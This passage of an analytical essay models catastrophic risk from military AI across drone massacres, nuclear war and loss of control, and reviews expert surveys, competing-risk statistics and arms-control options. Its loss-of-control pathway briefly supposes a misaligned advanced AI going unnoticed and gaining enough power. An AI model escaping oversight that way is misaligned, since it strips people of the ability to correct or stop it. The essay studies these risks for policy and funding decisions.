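The next task is to list the events that could start each pathway, giving each event its own row and the steps that must follow it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying together the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every event. A zero for autonomy would make the whole product zero, even though a person can do great harm with an AI that has no autonomy.

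| Starting event | Events a year, calm | Events a year, hostile | Later steps | Catastrophes a year, calm | Catastrophes a year, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a mass drone attack | 0.002 | 0.01 | Defences fail (10%); ten million die (50%) | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| False warning of a nuclear attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | Leader launches (0.2% if calm, 1% if hostile); ten million die (40%) | 0.04% | 0.2% |
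| Armed clash between nuclear powers | 0.02 | 0.1 | Someone uses a nuclear weapon (10%); ten million die (30%) | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| Attack on a rival's AI project | 0 | 0.05 | Nuclear response (20%); ten million die (50%) | 0 | 0.5% |
| Use of a misaligned advanced AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | Nobody notices in time (20%); it gains enough power (20%) | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last two rows apply only once advanced AI exists. The model treats a false warning during an armed clash as part of the clash, so that it doesn't count one launch twice.

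### Shared causes, links and changing rates

The model has two shared causes, hostility and the arrival of advanced AI. It splits the decade into two five-year periods, and both hostility and the state of AI can change between them. Its arrows are as follows.

| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility, years 1–5 (40% likely) | Hostility, years 6–10 | 80% likely if the first half was hostile, 20% if it was calm |
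| Hostility, years 1–5 | Advanced AI from year 6 | 70% likely if the first half was hostile, 50% if it was calm |
| Hostility, in either half | Mass drone attacks, launches after false warnings, armed clashes | Five times as frequent |
| Hostility, years 6–10 | Use of misaligned AI | Twice as frequent |
| Advanced AI | Loss of control | Becomes possible |
| Advanced AI and hostility together | Attacks on a rival's AI project, and so nuclear war | Become possible |

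In the last row, which links the pathways, fear of a rival's AI leads to a nuclear war. In the second row, a military rivalry can speed up AI development. Other links would need more arrows. For example, a frightening near miss in the first half might make hostility less likely in the second.

With these arrows, the chance of a catastrophe in one year depends on the situation. It is about 0.11% in a calm year without advanced AI and 0.55% in a hostile one. Once advanced AI exists, it is 0.51% in a calm year and 1.85% in a hostile one. When rates change over time, the formula for at least one event uses their sum:

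P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₜ)),

where λ₁ is the rate in the first year, λ₂ the rate in the second, and so on. If the whole decade is hostile and advanced AI arrives in the middle, the sum is 5 × 0.55% + 5 × 1.85% = 12%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 11.3%. That history has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4%. If the whole decade is calm and advanced AI doesn't arrive, the chance of a catastrophe is only 1.1%. There are eight possible histories, and the total is the average of their risks, weighted by how likely each one is.

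The risk added by military AI is the difference between the first run of the model and a second run without military AI. Suppose that, without military AI, the mass drone attack is impossible and the other four rates are a fifth lower.

| First catastrophe in the decade | With military AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing with drones | 0.26% | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 3.26% | 2.64% |
| Loss of control | 1.64% | 1.33% |
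| Any of them | 5.16% | 3.96% |

In this model, military AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. About half of that comes from nuclear war, and the rest is split fairly evenly between the other two pathways.

### Testing the inputs

A sensitivity test changes the inputs to see which ones matter. Each of the first five rows below shows the results when the yearly rate of catastrophe from one starting event is divided by three and when it is multiplied by three, with everything else unchanged.

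| Input changed | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Mass drone attacks | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| False warnings | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Armed clashes | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| Attacks on a rival's AI project | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Use of misaligned AI | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Advanced AI from year 6: impossible or certain | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| First five years: certainly calm or certainly hostile | 2.9% | 8.5% |

With these numbers, an analyst with limited time should focus on improving the estimates for hostility, misaligned AI and armed clashes, because a much better estimate of the drone risk would hardly change the total. This ranking depends on the invented figures. If mass drone attacks were ten times as likely as in the model, the total would be 7.4%, and these attacks would deserve the same attention as the other risks.

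Changing one input at a time can make an estimate look more reliable than it is, because an analyst who is too optimistic about one rate is probably too optimistic about the others. The true total is 14.3% if all five rates are three times too low, and 1.8% if they are all three times too high. Murray and colleagues preserve this kind of correlation by drawing a complete set of estimates from one expert at a time, so they never combine a pessimist's figure for one step with an optimist's figure for the next.

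The model's structure also needs testing. In the current version, each half of the decade is either entirely calm or entirely hostile. Barrett and colleagues' results suggest that a few weeks of acute crisis could matter as much as years of ordinary tension, so a second version should add a short crisis state with much higher rates. A third should allow the same software fault to cause both a false warning and an armed clash in the same week. If the ranking of inputs stays the same under these changes, it is more useful than any of the totals.

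### What simpler models would miss

In the model, the total risk is 5.2% per decade, but about 4 of those percentage points would remain without military AI. Reporting the total as a single "military AI risk" wouldn't show this. The risk also rises from 1.4% in the first five years to 3.7% in the next five, because advanced AI may arrive in between. Converting the total to a constant yearly rate would put the risk for the first five years at 2.6%. A government also couldn't tell from the total alone whether to buy better radar, negotiate over drones or test its AI models more thoroughly.

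Three separate trees would be much better. Each specialist could trace a pathway in detail, and over a short period the three results would add up to roughly the right total. But events that belong to two pathways could be left out of both. A nuclear specialist may omit an attack on a data centre because it concerns AI, while an AI specialist may omit it because the result is a nuclear war. Without that row, the model's total falls from 5.2% to 4.5%, so about an eighth of the risk would be missing from all three trees.

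Analysts who use separate trees can also recommend a policy that makes things worse. Suppose a government moves its AI development to a few secret, heavily protected sites. Careful staff there cut the use of misaligned AI by two-thirds. But rivals can no longer see or hack the project, so they become three times as likely to attack it physically. The chance of losing control falls from 1.6% to 0.5% in the AI specialist's tree, but the total risk in the joint model rises from 5.2% to 5.4%.

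The drawback of the joint model is its complexity. Even this small version has 24 inputs, which make 276 pairs that could be related, and it includes only a few of those relations. For a rough total over the next two or three years, it would be better to add up three separate trees. The joint model is worth the effort for decisions that affect more than one pathway, such as how to protect AI laboratories or how hard to compete with a rival.

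## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

An analyst can replace the invented numbers in the ten-year model with estimates from records of past incidents, the judgment of experts and forecasters, and simulations. All three sources are better for nuclear war than for drone massacres or loss of control of AI. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, whereas nobody has yet seen a drone attack that killed millions or an AI that people could not stop.

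### Incidents that stopped short of war

Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Turning the list into a probability also requires judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. Lewis and others argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

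Some invented numbers illustrate how much this dispute matters. If the 60 incidents had an average chance of 1 in 50 of becoming a war, the expected number of wars was 1.2, and the chance of no war was 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If the average chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected number was 0.006 and the chance of no war was 99.4%. The first estimate of the danger is 200 times the second, yet decades without a nuclear war would not be very surprising under either.

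More historical research does not always settle how likely an incident was to start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down and the submarine was never close to firing. An analyst could reasonably give this incident a large chance of starting a war or almost none.

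Eighty years without a nuclear war is good evidence against a yearly rate of 5%, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. If nuclear war has a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80λ), which is about 2% for a rate of 5%, 45% for 1% and 92% for 0.1%.

The historical record is even less useful for estimating the risk of human extinction. Whether that risk was 1% or 50% over the past century, anyone looking back would find no extinction, because an extinction would have left no one to observe it. This survivor bias is weaker for nuclear war, which some people would probably survive, and for a loss of control that people lived through.

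Technical records are more plentiful, but they seldom cover the rare combinations of events that matter. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 1985 study by Marsh of American false alarms between 1977 and 1983, which occurred about once a year. A Soviet land-based missile needed 27 minutes to arrive, or about 0.00005 of a year, so Marsh calculated that radar and satellites would both raise a false alarm within that time once in 20,000 years.

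That result is only valid if the two alarms are unrelated. If 5% of faults were common to both systems, as in the earlier missile-warning example, both would be wrong at the same time about once in 20 years, 1,000 times as often as that result implies. Marsh's data don't include a value for that share.

### What experts and forecasters think

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. The participants were 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

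If the risk is constant over time, the two medians equal about 2.4% and 0.5% per decade. The invented model's 3.3% for nuclear war is higher than both but well within the experts' range.

Nobody knows which group to believe. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about the next one to six months. In 2005, a survey for Senator Richard Lugar gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but if the estimate was right, there was still a four in five chance of no attack. Williams and colleagues had very few participants from East Asia and Eastern Europe, although they asked about Russia, China and Korea.

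The survey did include conditional questions. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and said that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. These answers do not measure cause and effect, because an expert who gives a higher risk if there is an invasion may be reacting to what it would reveal about relations between China and the United States, as well as to the fighting itself.

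In a second round, participants were told to consider only a policy's causal effects. One policy was for five nuclear powers to jointly assess the use of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk models. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. These figures are some of the most direct estimates of how much military AI matters to the nuclear pathway, though the policy would leave low-risk uses in place. The median participant also thought the risk would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect, although many expected some effect. This is a reason for caution about the argument that AI will start a war by finding hidden forces.

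People find it hard to keep conditional probabilities consistent. The overall chance of a catastrophe must lie between its chance if some event happens and its chance if the event does not. Someone who gives a 5% risk overall cannot consistently give 4% if Taiwan is invaded and 3% if it is not. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants because it broke this rule or contradicted the person's written reasons. They dropped fewer than 5% of all forecasts, but the participants were specialists and skilled forecasters who typically spent nine hours on the surveys. A questionnaire about every link between three pathways would be even harder to answer consistently.

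### Surveys about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, so its figures cannot be used directly in a model with a threshold of ten million deaths. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

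If the 10% and 15% came from one consistent forecaster, the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Subtracting one figure from the other gives 5%, which is right only if the two kinds of catastrophe never happen together. The chance is about 5.6% if they are independent, and 15% if AI catastrophes only ever happen alongside others. The answers don't give enough information to choose between these cases.

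The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the non-AI risks substantial on their own. If a president ordered a nuclear strike after bad advice from a chatbot, some respondents might count the war as an AI catastrophe and others might not.

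People disagree more about the size of the AI risk than about the risk of nuclear war. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

National security specialists are divided too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 of them, with support from the institute that Aguirre co-founded. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable, but they disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. This disagreement bears on the ten-year model's 20% chance that nobody notices a misaligned AI in time, which directly multiplies the risk of losing control.

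None of these surveys reports the chance of losing control of AI after a nuclear war, or of nuclear war after an attack on a rival's data centre. The nearest equivalent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that experts' median estimate of a yearly biological risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Similar questions about military AI would be useful, especially if the same people also estimated the chance of each catastrophe separately and explained the link.

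### What simulations can add

Simulations can show how a tendency changes with conditions, as Payne's wargames did with deadlines, but they cannot give the probability of a war.

The same problem affects simulations that represent states or officials as simple agents following rules. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) contrasts them with weather models. Meteorologists can check a forecast against the next day's weather and adjust the model, but there are almost no data for adjusting a model of nuclear risk.

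### Why dependence is harder to estimate

Suppose two kinds of disaster each happen in 1% of years. A thousand years of records would contain about ten of each, enough for a rough estimate of both rates. But if the disasters were independent, they would happen in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. Detecting that they actually coincide twice as often would require tens of thousands of years of records.

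A catastrophe can also prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened next. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) studied this problem for animals exposed to several causes of death. In his model, each animal has a potential survival time for each cause, meaning the age at which that cause would kill it if there were no others. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause.

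Tsiatis proved that for any such data, some set of independent survival times would produce the same data. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit perfectly even when the causes are strongly related, so a good fit is no evidence that they are independent.

For example, suppose 100 worlds start out alike. Nuclear war is possible only in the first five years, and loss of control only in the next five, once advanced AI exists. Twenty worlds have a nuclear war. Of the other 80, 20 lose control of AI and 60 have no catastrophe. Nobody can observe how many of the 20 worlds that had a war would otherwise have lost control.

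| Assumption about the 20 worlds that had a war | Would have lost control without the war | Catastrophes avoided by preventing every war |
|---|---|---|
| The worlds prone to war are safe from AI | 0 | 20 |
| The two risks are independent | 5 | 15 |
| The worlds prone to war are also reckless with AI | 20 | 0 |

Assuming independence gives five because loss of control occurred in a quarter of the 80 peaceful worlds. All three assumptions fit the observations perfectly, but they give different values for preventing nuclear war. The ten-year model counts only the first catastrophe in each decade, so even perfect data on first catastrophes would not show how its pathways depend on each other.

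The error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of animals would survive to age 10 if the first disease were the only one. An analyst who wrongly assumed the two diseases were independent would calculate 0.25%.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) offers a partial solution. It shows that researchers can sometimes recover the dependence between the risks if they also have data on other factors that influence them. A medical study might have such data, including age and blood pressure, for thousands of patients, but researchers studying global catastrophes have only one world to observe, and the events in question have not yet happened.

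Smaller events are a more promising source of data because records continue after them. Researchers could check whether armed clashes, false alarms and serious AI failures become more common in the same months, and whether they all become more common when international tension rises. Such a pattern would be evidence of a shared cause, although the links between small incidents may differ from those between catastrophes. Until researchers do this work, estimates of dependence will come mostly from judgment, and a modeller should try several values.

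### When the inputs swamp the result

Aguirre's estimate of the cost of autonomous weapons is a simple multiplication:

expected deaths = chance of nuclear war × relative increase in that chance × deaths in the war.

Aguirre used a 0.5–20% chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, a 10% relative increase in that chance, and one to seven billion deaths if the war happens. The lowest result is 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000 expected deaths. The highest is 0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion = 140 million, which he rounds up to 150 million.

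The highest result is 280 times the lowest because the chance of war varies by a factor of 40 and the number of deaths by a factor of seven. The 10% increase is the only input that concerns autonomous weapons, but it doesn't widen the range because Aguirre used a single value for it. If it could be anything from 1% to 30%, the range would widen to between 50,000 and 420 million deaths. If the weapons instead made nuclear war 10% less likely, the same calculation would give 500,000 to 140 million lives saved.

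Long chains make this problem worse. In workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters estimated the chance that crises in which 25 people had already died would move through five further stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by that adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

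For one crisis with China, the estimates for the final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of about 100 billion billion. Much of that gap makes no practical difference, since one in ten billion and one in a million billion both effectively mean "never". But ordinary disagreements about each step also grow quickly when the steps are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Breaking a pathway into more steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but each added step needs another estimate, and the errors can compound.

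### When the model itself is wrong

Wide ranges still assume that the model has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the estimate should be just over one in a million, with almost all of the risk coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

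An argument can fail because of errors in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. A nuclear risk model might wrongly assume that leaders always act rationally, leave out deliberate deception, or contain a spreadsheet error. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. They also suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and that many flawed papers are never retracted.

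This correction matters most for very low estimates, such as Marsh's figure of once in 20,000 years. A 1% chance that the two sensors share a fault that makes them fail together once in 20 years would raise the yearly chance of a double false alarm from 0.005% to about 0.055%, or 11 times as much. The 5.2% total in the ten-year model is less sensitive. A 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, with a 10% risk in that case, would raise the total only to 6.2%.

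When a risk estimate is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because nearly every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk, which they agree is true in general.

A second argument reduces the danger only if it is independent of the first, because then both would have to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues used Marsh's records of false alarms in their own model, so an error in those records would affect both studies.

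### What a model can do without a reliable total

Governments use numerical probabilities despite these problems. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence agencies in 2022 saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The fear of nuclear use apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

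*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to use rough and disputed probabilities when they must make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. Baum adds that some choices cannot be assessed in words alone. For example, if nuclear weapons make wars rarer but deadlier, their net effect depends on how much rarer and how much deadlier.

A rough total may still be useful. Hellman, who made the four-step estimate, suggests starting with one limit that is clearly too high and another that is clearly too low, then narrowing the range by a factor of ten at a time. A 1% chance of nuclear war per day is too high, since it would leave less than a 3% chance of avoiding war for a year. He thinks one in a million per year is too low. He arrives at about 1% per year, give or take a factor of ten. The National Academies consider the method worth investigating but note that it has had little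 testing. They expect analysis to be more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a command system's communications work as intended, because a government often knows a great deal about its own equipment.

A model can also rank causes when nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk. Participants in the Carnegie workshops disagreed hugely about the overall risk, but their estimates implied fairly similar rankings of which steps would be most valuable to make less likely. The later steps, after a nuclear alert, usually ranked highest. Part of that agreement comes from the method, which measured success by attacks on US states, because the later steps lie on most routes to such an attack. Participants struggled to suggest practical ways to make those steps less likely, so the more useful finding may be that preventing an early nuclear alert was both valuable and easier to plan for.

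Such rankings are limited because, as the National Academies point out, analysts generally need an absolute risk before they can calculate a relative one. Within a single chain, they can often do without it. If better training halves the chance that a leader launches after a false alarm, it halves the risk from false alarms, whatever that risk was. But comparisons between pathways depend on the absolute risks. A policy that cuts the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth would remove about 0.5 percentage points per decade by the experts' median estimate, but only 0.1 by the superforecasters'. A project that removed 0.3 points of AI risk would therefore remove less risk than that policy if the experts are right, but three times as much if the superforecasters are.

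## Deciding which pathway to work on

A donor with $100 million could spend it all on preventing the most likely catastrophe or divide it among efforts to prevent several. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best division for a simple case and tests whether people find it.

In their model, humanity faces several independent risks and the goal is to survive all of them. The chance of doing so is a product:

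P(survive everything) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, and v is the share of the budget spent on it. The remaining term, a, is how much the chance of survival would rise if that risk received the whole budget.

When humanity's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each risk, the project that multiplies one of those chances by the most does the most good, even if it adds fewer percentage points. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%, whereas raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

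The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call its complacency. Spending on a risk raises its chance of survival, and so raises its ratio. The best plan is to spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until it catches up with the next lowest, then spend equally on both, and so on until the money runs out. If k risks end up receiving money, c is a risk's ratio at the start and c̄ is the average of those k ratios, each of the k risks receives

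v = 1/k + (c̄ − c).

The others receive nothing. Here is an invented example with three risks.

| Risk | Chance of survival (s) | Gain from the whole budget (a) | Ratio s/a | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | 75% |
| B | 40% | 40 points | 1 | 25% |
| C | 90% | 9 points | 10 | 0 |

With no spending, the chance of surviving all three pathways is 7.2%. Dividing the budget in the best way raises it to 22.5%, spending everything on A raises it to 21.6%, and splitting the budget evenly raises it to 16.5%.

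### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues gave problems like this to 2,072 people in the United States. Each participant had an imaginary $100 million to divide among three disasters, and knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would help. The 783 people in the first experiment each solved six problems from a set of 120.

Participants spread the money too evenly across the three risks. Entropy, a measure of spread, is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same amount. It averaged 1.03 for the participants' answers and 0.83 for the best answers. Participants gave more to risks that responded well to money, but they gave too little weight to how low the chance of survival was.

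Two other groups saw the same problems reworded. The first, of 797 people, saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. The second, of 492, also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding it, which contains all the information in the ratio. Neither version improved the answers. The extra factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

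Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. This suits military AI because a complete budget can include effects that cross from one pathway to another. However, the participants were members of the public, and officials might do better. In the problems they were given, the last dollar spent on a risk did as much good as the first, whereas real projects usually have diminishing returns. That is a good reason to spread money more evenly than under the formula.

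### When every risk is small

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk affects priorities much less when catastrophes are unlikely. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small reduction in the larger risk raises overall survival by 10% more than an equal percentage-point reduction in the smaller one, because 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If the chances are 80% and 99%, the difference is about 24%. In the invented hostility example, the average risks ranged from 0.44% for a mass drone attack to 4.5% for loss of control. If these risks were independent, a small reduction in the risk of loss of control would raise overall survival by only about 4% more than an equal reduction in the drone risk.

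The estimates themselves are far less accurate than that. Anyone who thinks each risk is below about 10% can ignore the product and compare projects by the percentage points of risk each removes per dollar.

The product of the two survival probabilities matters a great deal to pessimists. Preventing a nuclear war would do little good if AI was going to cause a catastrophe anyway, so giving advanced AI a 90% chance of ending in disaster is a poor reason to work on nuclear war instead, even if that seems a more hopeful cause. With a 10% chance of surviving AI and a 97.5% chance of avoiding nuclear war, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point helps nearly ten times as much as cutting the nuclear risk by one point.

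For the military pathways, the assumption of independence is the more serious limitation. The model assumes that each dollar affects a single risk, so it can't represent a peace agreement that lowers several risks at once. Nor can it represent measures that lower one risk but raise another, such as moving AI development to secret sites that rivals may then attack. It also assumes that a second catastrophe makes no difference, which makes sense after human extinction but not after a war that kills ten million people, when there would still be a lot left to protect.

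### A shared cause or a single pathway

In the hostility example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.38% with great-power hostility and 4.16% without it. The example can include a measure that works on this shared cause. Suppose a donor can fund either a peace project that cuts the chance of hostility from 30% to 25%, or a nuclear project that cuts the risk of nuclear war by a fifth with or without hostility.

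The peace project lowers the total by 0.05 × (14.38% − 4.16%) = 0.51 percentage points. The nuclear project lowers it by 0.46 percentage points, from 7.23% to 6.77%.

A specialist in nuclear war would not see a close contest. The peace project takes 0.25 points off the nuclear risk and the nuclear project takes off 0.50. The peace project wins only because it also takes 0.25 points off the risk of losing control and 0.04 off the risk of a mass drone attack. (These add up to slightly more than 0.51 because the catastrophes can overlap.)

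Fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Peace project | Nuclear project |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.51 points | 0.46 points |
| Hostility falls only to 27% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Nuclear risk falls by 7% instead of a fifth | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Loss of control is impossible this decade | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| The peace project has a 50% chance of working, the nuclear project 80% | 0.26 | 0.37 |

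The fifth and the 7% are the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates for a joint review of AI in nuclear command. No comparable estimate exists for a project that reduces hostility, and one would be hard to produce. A defence ministry can measure whether its leaders have more minutes to check a warning more easily than whether two governments fear each other less. That is a reason to give the peace project a lower chance of working.

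Cost could also determine which project to choose. If the peace project costs over 10% more than the nuclear one, it removes less risk per dollar. In practice, it could cost far more or far less, since "reducing hostility" might mean arranging a few meetings between retired generals or changing the foreign policy of two superpowers.

The choice also depends on the donor's view of AI. If advanced AI is decades away, the nuclear project is clearly better for now. If it may arrive within a few years, and a permanent loss of control would be much worse than a nuclear war, the peace project is better even if its chance of success is fairly low. A donor who can afford both should probably fund both, because their effects barely overlap. Together they remove 0.93 points, compared with 0.97 for the sum of their separate effects.

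### Banning weapons as a precedent

People who work on military AI disagree about a similar choice. Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute want to prohibit some autonomous weapons. Aguirre would start with weapons that are easy to abuse and give major powers little military advantage, such as small drones that hunt people. He would keep most automated defences against missiles and other unmanned objects legal, and leave the cases in between to negotiators. Weapons that stayed legal could still be subject to rules on exports, tracking and human control.

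A ban on drones that hunt people would directly address the mass-killing pathway. It would do much less about nuclear war, because the clashes between machines that worried Aguirre most involve weapons outside this first group. It could affect loss of control of advanced AI only as a precedent, by giving rival governments practice at agreeing on limits.

The case for a ban depends heavily on that precedent. In the hostility example, a ban that halved the risk of a mass drone attack would lower the total by 0.20 points. If the experience also helped governments cut the risk of losing control by a tenth, the total would fall by another 0.43 points. With these numbers, about two-thirds of the ban's value comes from an effect that nobody has shown to exist. A donor who doubts the precedent should value the ban much less, unless they think mass drone attacks are far more likely than the example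 assumes.

The reader who criticised Aguirre's essay doubted that this was the best available practice, and thought agreements on civilian AI or supercomputers would be easier to reach. Aguirre replied that there was little public or political demand for such agreements, and that the point was to reach one on something that matters to armed forces. His reply is persuasive about what would count as a good test. But the critic also predicted that AI weapons would become harder to regulate as they became more useful in battle, and the war in Ukraine supports this prediction. Most of the drones there still have pilots, but an army that inflicts most of its enemy's losses with drones will be reluctant to give up autonomous ones.

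The critic also objected that a ban would take away a chance to practise building autonomous systems responsibly. Aguirre answered that armed forces could practise on non-lethal machines and defences, which he does not expect any treaty to ban.

### Confidence-building between rivals

In research for Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl advises donors not to focus on a legally binding ban. He argues that a treaty is not the most achievable solution, and that the largest campaigning organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm and neglect the risk of escalation. He recommends that donors instead support research on that risk and confidence-building measures among the states most likely to use these weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them. These measures aim to make conflict less likely through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons as arms control does.

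Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Participants worked through a crisis set in 2030, with American and Chinese forces facing each other in a part of the South China Sea crowded with uncrewed ships and aircraft. They discussed measures including a hotline, reports on accidents, signals that show how autonomous a craft is, areas closed to autonomous craft, and special limits on autonomy in systems that can carry nuclear weapons. Governments could also declare that their armed machines would never fire first.

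Some of the work is technical. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their forces, but the rules' definition of a military vessel seems to leave out uncrewed craft. Changing the definition is easier than negotiating a new treaty, and it could prevent a mid-crisis argument about whether the rules apply.

The field is also small. Founders Pledge's fund gave $100,000 to the project and advised another fund to give the same amount. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. If that was roughly right, extra money should go further here than in a crowded field, although Founders Pledge was describing a project it had funded.

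Confidence-building measures mostly affect armed clashes, and therefore the nuclear pathway. If regular contact also reduced hostility, they could lower the risk on all three pathways. They would not protect civilians whose own government attacked them with drones.

Both sides in the earlier example could keep a promise not to fire first, and their fleets of robot boats could still destroy each other, because each side would believe it was shooting second. The promise therefore works best alongside a hotline and a rule that a person must approve return fire.

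### Side effects

Each of the measures below could make something else worse.

| Measure | Pathways it acts on | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on drones that hunt people | Mass killing; also loss of control, if it sets a precedent | A nuclear power with a weak army might rely more on nuclear weapons |
| Hotline and rules for incidents | Nuclear war; all three, if they reduce hostility | Leaders who trust the rules might send more machines into disputed areas |
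| Areas closed to autonomous craft | Nuclear war | The boundaries could show where missile submarines hide |
| Human approval of every nuclear launch | Nuclear war | Nuclear threats might be slightly less credible |
| Verified limits on the race for advanced AI | Loss of control; also nuclear war, because rivals have less reason to attack | A country that cheated could gain a lead |

Several of these harms affect how a measure should be designed, but none is a good reason to reject it outright. For example, negotiators could draw a closed area much larger than the waters that submarines use. A ban should also exempt interceptor drones, since banning them would weaken defences against a mass attack.

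### Would the rules hold?

Sceptics doubt that any government would keep its promises about autonomous weapons, mainly because nobody could check. A piloted drone differs from an autonomous one in its software, which an observer cannot see from a distance. The Washington workshop therefore dealt with all uncrewed craft together.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare inspecting AI models with inspecting nuclear missiles. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no equivalent measurement for a harmful tendency in an AI model. Methods for examining a model's inner workings exist, but they do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept. Fujimoto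 and Benz also note that negotiations are slow and AI changes quickly, so the rules may apply to outdated systems by the time they are agreed. They suggest that this may be the wrong time for arms control on AI, and point to confidence-building measures as another option.

Some history supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, Aguirre's preferred model. Even limits that inspectors can check may not last. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

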